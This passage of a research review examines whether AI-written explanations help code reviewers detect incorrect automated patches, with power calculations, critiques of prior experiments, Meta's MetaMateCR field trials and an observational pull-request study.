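Because every participant read an explanation and all eight analyses contained flaws, the study can't show whether the explanations helped or whether participants would also have criticised sound analyses. Participants were suspicious and had a financial incentive to find the mistakes, but they still didn't find them reliably, perhaps because checking was too difficult.

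### What the accounts predict for patches

Reviewers can check a patch by running code or tracing it by hand. Running code can be quick if the explanation gives an input on which the patched program might fail, but the reviewer must know the correct output. Rerunning the original tests adds nothing for a plausible patch, which already passes them. Tracing can be slow because a reviewer may have to follow a value through several functions to check one sentence of the explanation.

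For the Django patch in the opening section, the explanation "the password now goes into an environment variable" would be true but would give a reviewer nothing useful to check. The explanation "this assumes the password is text" would point to the fault. An explanation that included the numeric password `12345` would let the reviewer run the code and see it fail.

If explanations reduce reliance on wrong answers by making them easier to check, the numeric example should prevent the most false acceptances, especially for patches that are hard to understand. An accurate paraphrase of the code should help little, which fits the results for exact comments on assertions. The gains from Wang and colleagues' table of program values also fit, though their tool also grouped the patches. No experiment has kept the patches the same and varied only how hard their explanations are to check, or tested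 whether reviewers use those explanations more carefully when the stakes are higher.

If the persuasion account is right, even an uninformative explanation will make reviewers accept more patches, both correct and incorrect. An experiment could test this by showing reviewers a real explanation, no explanation, or text of the same length that only states that the patch fixes the bug. If the empty text raised acceptance as much as the real explanation, the explanation's content would not be responsible for the increase. This comparison has not been tested for patches. The closest evidence is mixed. Under-specified comments raised confidence in assertions, but comments in general didn't detectably make people accept more assertions.

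The content account fits the contrast between AutoSD's visibly failed investigation of BIP002 and its convincing explanation of ARHE105. If it is right, explanations of wrong patches will do more harm as models get better at avoiding contradictions, unless those models also explain their uncertainty. Testing this would require explanations from current models, because most of the evidence on misleading explanations comes from models released between 2019 and 2024.

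Nobody has tested arguments for and against a patch on reviewers. If the results for factual claims also hold for patches, reviewers who see a general argument against each patch will accept fewer wrong patches but also reject more correct ones. Including an input that is supposed to make the patch fail might prevent these extra rejections, because a reviewer can run it and discard the argument if the patch works. An experiment could isolate the effect of the input by giving all reviewers the same argument against a patch and only half of them an input to run.

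## What the experiments were able to detect

An experiment can detect a change in false acceptance only if reviewers judge enough incorrect patches, both with and without explanations. Most of the experiments on code collected few such judgments, and some collected none. In the table, an incorrect item is a wrong patch, a wrong assertion or, for Gao and colleagues, a wrong AI recommendation.

| Experiment | Explanations randomised? | Incorrect items | Judgments of incorrect items per condition | Participants | Main outcomes | Source of the explanations |
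|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fry and colleagues (2012) | Varied for the same patch | Probably most of the 18 GenProg patches | None, because nobody judged correctness | 102 students and crowdworkers | Answers to questions about code | DeltaDoc |
| Alarcon and colleagues (2020) | Yes | Assumed to be none | None | 51 programmers | Trust, use | Comments older than the repairs |
| Papotti and colleagues (2024) | No explanations | 17 of 34 (50%), plus 10 partly correct | About 1,200, all in one condition | 72 master's students | Verdict on each patch | None |
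| Kang and colleagues | Yes | 4 of 12 (33%) | About 20 | 14 students, 6 professionals | Accuracy, time | ChatGPT, with real debugger output |
| Kaufman and colleagues | Yes | 26 of 52 (50%) | About 72 | 86 programmers, two thirds of them professionals | Accuracy, confidence, time | GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 |
| Gao and colleagues | Yes, with a faulty shuffle | None | None | 34 online recruits, 16 of them developers | Trust, agreement, time | GPT-4o |
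| Iannone and colleagues | No, only authorship labels | None | None | 111 students, 14 professionals | Choice between two patches | Only the comments inside the patches |

Kang and colleagues' count is low because each of their 20 participants judged only two incorrect patches, about half of them with an explanation. Kaufman and colleagues had more participants but spread 719 responses over ten combinations of assertion and comment.

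Gao and colleagues calculated in advance that they needed 34 people to detect differences between the three levels of explanation, and they recruited exactly that many. They assumed a medium-sized effect and a correlation of 0.5 between one person's results in different conditions. The experiment didn't include bad advice, so it couldn't test whether explanations expose it.

### How many judgments an experiment needs

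Statistical power is the chance that an experiment will produce a significant result if a real effect of a given size exists. Researchers usually aim for 80% power and treat p-values below 0.05 as significant. To compare false acceptance without explanations (F₁) and with them (F₂), the number of judgments of incorrect patches needed in each condition is roughly:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [F₁(1 − F₁) + F₂(1 − F₂)] ÷ (F₁ − F₂)²

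The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. The term in square brackets measures how much yes-or-no answers vary by chance. If explanations cut false acceptance from 50% to 40%, that term is 0.49 and n is about 385 judgments per condition, or 770 in total. 154 reviewers could supply these by judging five incorrect patches each. Detecting a fall from 50% to 45% would take about four times as many judgments.

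The same formula gives the smallest change that an experiment with n judgments per condition can reliably detect. If both rates are near 50%, where answers vary most, this is about 2.8 × √(0.5 ÷ n). For Kang and colleagues' 20 judgments per condition, it is 44 percentage points. An exact test, which suits small samples better, gives a similar answer, a fall in false acceptance from 50% to about 8%. For Kaufman and colleagues' 72 judgments, the formula gives 23 points. Pooling all four types of comment and comparing them with no comment lowers this only to 18 points, and the pool mixes accurate comments with inaccurate ones.

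If explanations cut false acceptance from 50% to 40%, Kang and colleagues had at most a one-in-ten chance of finding a significant change, and Kaufman and colleagues had less than a one-in-four chance for any one type of comment. With 20 judgments per condition, a difference has to reach about 31 points to be significant, so an experiment that detected a true ten-point effect would overstate it at least threefold.

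### Repeated judgments and reused patches

The figure of 385 assumes that the judgments are independent, as if each came from a different person looking at a different patch. Five judgments from one person are worth less than five from different people, because a lenient reviewer tends to be lenient every time. If each person works in only one condition, the required number grows by this factor:

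1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of judgments per reviewer and ρ is the correlation between judgments by the same reviewer. With five judgments and a correlation of 0.1, the factor is 1.4, and the experiment needs 216 reviewers instead of 154. A within-subjects design avoids much of this increase, because a reviewer's leniency affects both conditions.

Reusing a few patches is a harder problem to fix, because recruiting more reviewers doesn't make those patches more typical. An explanation may help reviewers recognize one incorrect patch but make them miss another, as seems to have happened with AutoSD. If the effect of explanations varies between patches with a standard deviation of 20 points, an average estimated from four incorrect patches has a standard error of 10 points, even if thousands of people judge each one. Under the same assumption, detecting an average change of 10 points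 would take at least 32 incorrect patches with unlimited reviewers, or 100 incorrect patches with about 560 judgments per condition.

Kaufman and colleagues did better in this respect, with 26 incorrect assertions. But they collected fewer than three responses, on average, for each pairing of an assertion with a comment condition, too few to show which comments helped or misled people.

Researchers can't simply ask each person for more judgments. In Kaufman and colleagues' pilot study, participants began to lose attention after ten items. Kang and colleagues split their 12 patches between two groups because reviewing all of them could take too long. Still, it is possible to collect enough judgments. Papotti and colleagues obtained about 1,200 judgments of wrong patches from 72 students, although their experiment included too few different wrong patches.

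### Detecting better judgment

To tell whether explanations improve reviewers' judgment or only make them stricter, an experiment must test the interaction described in the opening section. This test compares four rates instead of two, and each rate has its own random error. Suppose explanations cut false acceptance from 50% to 40% and leave acceptance of correct patches at 70%. Detecting this ten-point interaction takes about 715 judgments in each of the four groups, or 2,860 in total. Detecting the fall in false acceptance alone takes about 770 in total.

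Larger interactions are much easier to detect. Detecting the twenty-point interaction in outcome A from the opening section takes about 161 judgments per group, or 644 in total, before any allowance for repeated judgments. Kaufman and colleagues collected more than 644, but they had ten groups, so they could reliably detect only interactions of about 33 points or more when comparing one type of comment with none. If they had tested only exact comments against no comments, the same number of responses would have given about 180 per group, enough to detect outcome A. The 2 × 3 follow-up that Gao and colleagues propose would divide its decisions among six groups.

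### How closely the tasks resembled real review

Even a large experiment can be a poor guide to everyday review if its tasks are too artificial. AutoSD handles only bugs within a single function or method. Kaufman and colleagues used functions so short that one assertion could summarise most of a function's behaviour, and Gao and colleagues chose changes that people could understand without opening other files. A real patch may alter several files and depend on code the reviewer has never read.

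Kaufman and colleagues expect people to judge complex code even less well. Explanations might also help more with complex code, as the highlighted paths did on the largest mazes in Vasconcelos and colleagues' experiments. So a weak effect on small functions doesn't rule out a stronger one on large changes.

Students and online recruits also differ from maintainers, who know what the software is for and have to deal with the consequences of a bad patch. Gao and colleagues found no consistent differences by job or level of experience, but they had only 34 participants to divide into groups. Maintainers might learn little from an explanation of familiar code, or they might be better at noticing when the explanation is false.

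Maintainers may also have less time. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), developers interviewed or surveyed about AI-assisted coding complain of more and larger changes to review. At one mid-sized company cited in the paper, staff were ordered to double their output with AI. The review load rose to match, and AI review largely replaced human review.

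The four most recent experiments in the table used survey forms or web pages instead of participants' own programming tools. Iannone and colleagues showed the patches as screenshots, and one of Gao and colleagues' participants wrote, "I'd like to run the code and test it." Not being able to run the code could hide a benefit of explanations, because an input suggested by an explanation is most useful to someone who can try it.

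Wrong items were also unusually common. They made up half of Kaufman and colleagues' assertions and a third of Kang and colleagues' patches, compared with about a fifth of the test-passing patches that Yu and colleagues checked. Reviewers who rarely see a wrong patch have less reason to look for one, so these experiments may overstate how carefully people check at work. But an experiment with a realistic mix needs more reviewers. If one patch in five is wrong, someone who judges ten patches sees only two wrong ones, so collecting 770 judgments of wrong patches takes 385 reviewers.

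Newer models now outperform all the language models that wrote the explanations. Kaufman and colleagues argue that their results should still apply because they studied human understanding, not the models' abilities. This is plausible for accurate comments, which people probably read much the same way whichever model wrote them. It is less convincing for explanations of wrong code, which may change as models improve.

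Nguyen Tung and colleagues have released their labelled explanations, so researchers could sample a repair tool's real mistakes from them for an experiment, though this collection will also go out of date.

### How to run a field trial

A company can avoid many of these problems by randomising what reviewers see during their ordinary work. *AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (Maddila, Ghorbani and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta did this with AI patches. When a Meta reviewer asks for a change to a colleague's code, a tool called MetaMateCR can write a patch to make it. The tool displays the patch if it passes the automated checks or the reviewer approves it.

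The first trial ran from 17 October to 21 November 2024 and compared patches from GPT-4o with no AI patches. Code changes spent 5.5% longer in review when reviewers could see the AI patches (p = 0.029). Reviewers also spent 6.7% more time looking at each change according to the paper's results table, or 5.5% more according to its text. Engineers' comments suggested that reviewers felt they had to check the AI's patch before approving their colleague's code.

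In a second randomised trial, which began on 22 November, Meta collapsed the patches for reviewers but left them visible to the code's authors. Time in review was only 0.42% longer than without AI patches, a difference that chance could easily explain (p = 0.86). Authors applied patches for about 11% of the comments that called for a code change, the same as in the first trial.

Maddila and colleagues didn't measure how many wrong patches people accepted. Meta treated the extra review time as a harm and collapsing the patches as the solution, but people may have spent some of that time on useful checking. The steady rate at which authors applied patches doesn't rule this out, because the same number of accepted patches could include more wrong ones. *DeputyDev* (2025) reports a trial with over 200 engineers in which an AI review assistant made reviews faster, but this doesn't show whether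 people's decisions improved.

A trial of explanations would show the patches to every reviewer and randomise only who also saw the explanations. The tool would write an explanation for every patch but display it to only half of the reviewers, and each reviewer would stay in the same group throughout. The review system would record whether each reviewer accepted the patch, rejected it or asked for more information, and how long they took.

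Determining which patches were correct would take the most work. Experts who didn't know which patches had come with explanations would have to assess a random sample of all the patches, including rejected ones. Checking only the accepted patches would show how many of them were wrong, but not what share of all wrong patches reviewers had accepted. If one patch in five is wrong, finding 385 wrong ones per condition means assessing about 3,850 patches in total. Stronger tests, like those Yu and colleagues wrote, could identify many of the wrong patches with less work.

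### What 80,000 pull requests can't show

Records of past reviews are much larger than any of these experiments. *The Value of Effective Pull Request Description* (Pirouzkhah, Wurzel Gonçalves and Bacchelli, 2026) analysed 80,000 pull requests (proposed code changes) from 156 GitHub projects. It used a language model to identify what each description contained, and regressions to relate those contents to outcomes such as whether the project merged (accepted) the change. The data end in 2019, before language models were widely used to write such descriptions.

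Pull requests whose descriptions explained the code had 1.21 times the odds of merging, after adjustment for other factors. Those that asked for a particular kind of feedback had 1.72 times the odds. The paper describes the second group as 64–72% more likely to be merged, but those percentages are increases in the odds, not the probability. If projects merged 80% of pull requests without such a request, 1.72 times the odds would mean merging about 87% of those with one.

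These associations can't show that descriptions caused pull requests to be merged, because contributors chose what to write. Descriptions were more common in older projects and for changes that included tests, and less common from contributors who had already submitted many pull requests. Core project members were more likely to ask for a specific kind of feedback. Any of these differences could affect merging, regardless of what the description contains.

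Pirouzkhah and colleagues adjusted for several such factors, which made a large difference for one part of the description, the link to a related issue. Pull requests with such a link had 25% higher odds of merging before the adjustment but only 9% higher odds afterwards, which was no longer significant. The researchers acknowledge that other factors may remain. For instance, a careful contributor may write both sounder code and a fuller description, and projects would then merge more of the changes with fuller descriptions even if reviewers never read the descriptions.

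Merged patches can also be incorrect. If descriptions persuaded reviewers to accept bad code, the association with merging would be just as positive. More pull requests would make the estimate more precise but solve neither problem. A trial with a few thousand judgments could address both by randomising the explanations and checking whether the patches are correct.
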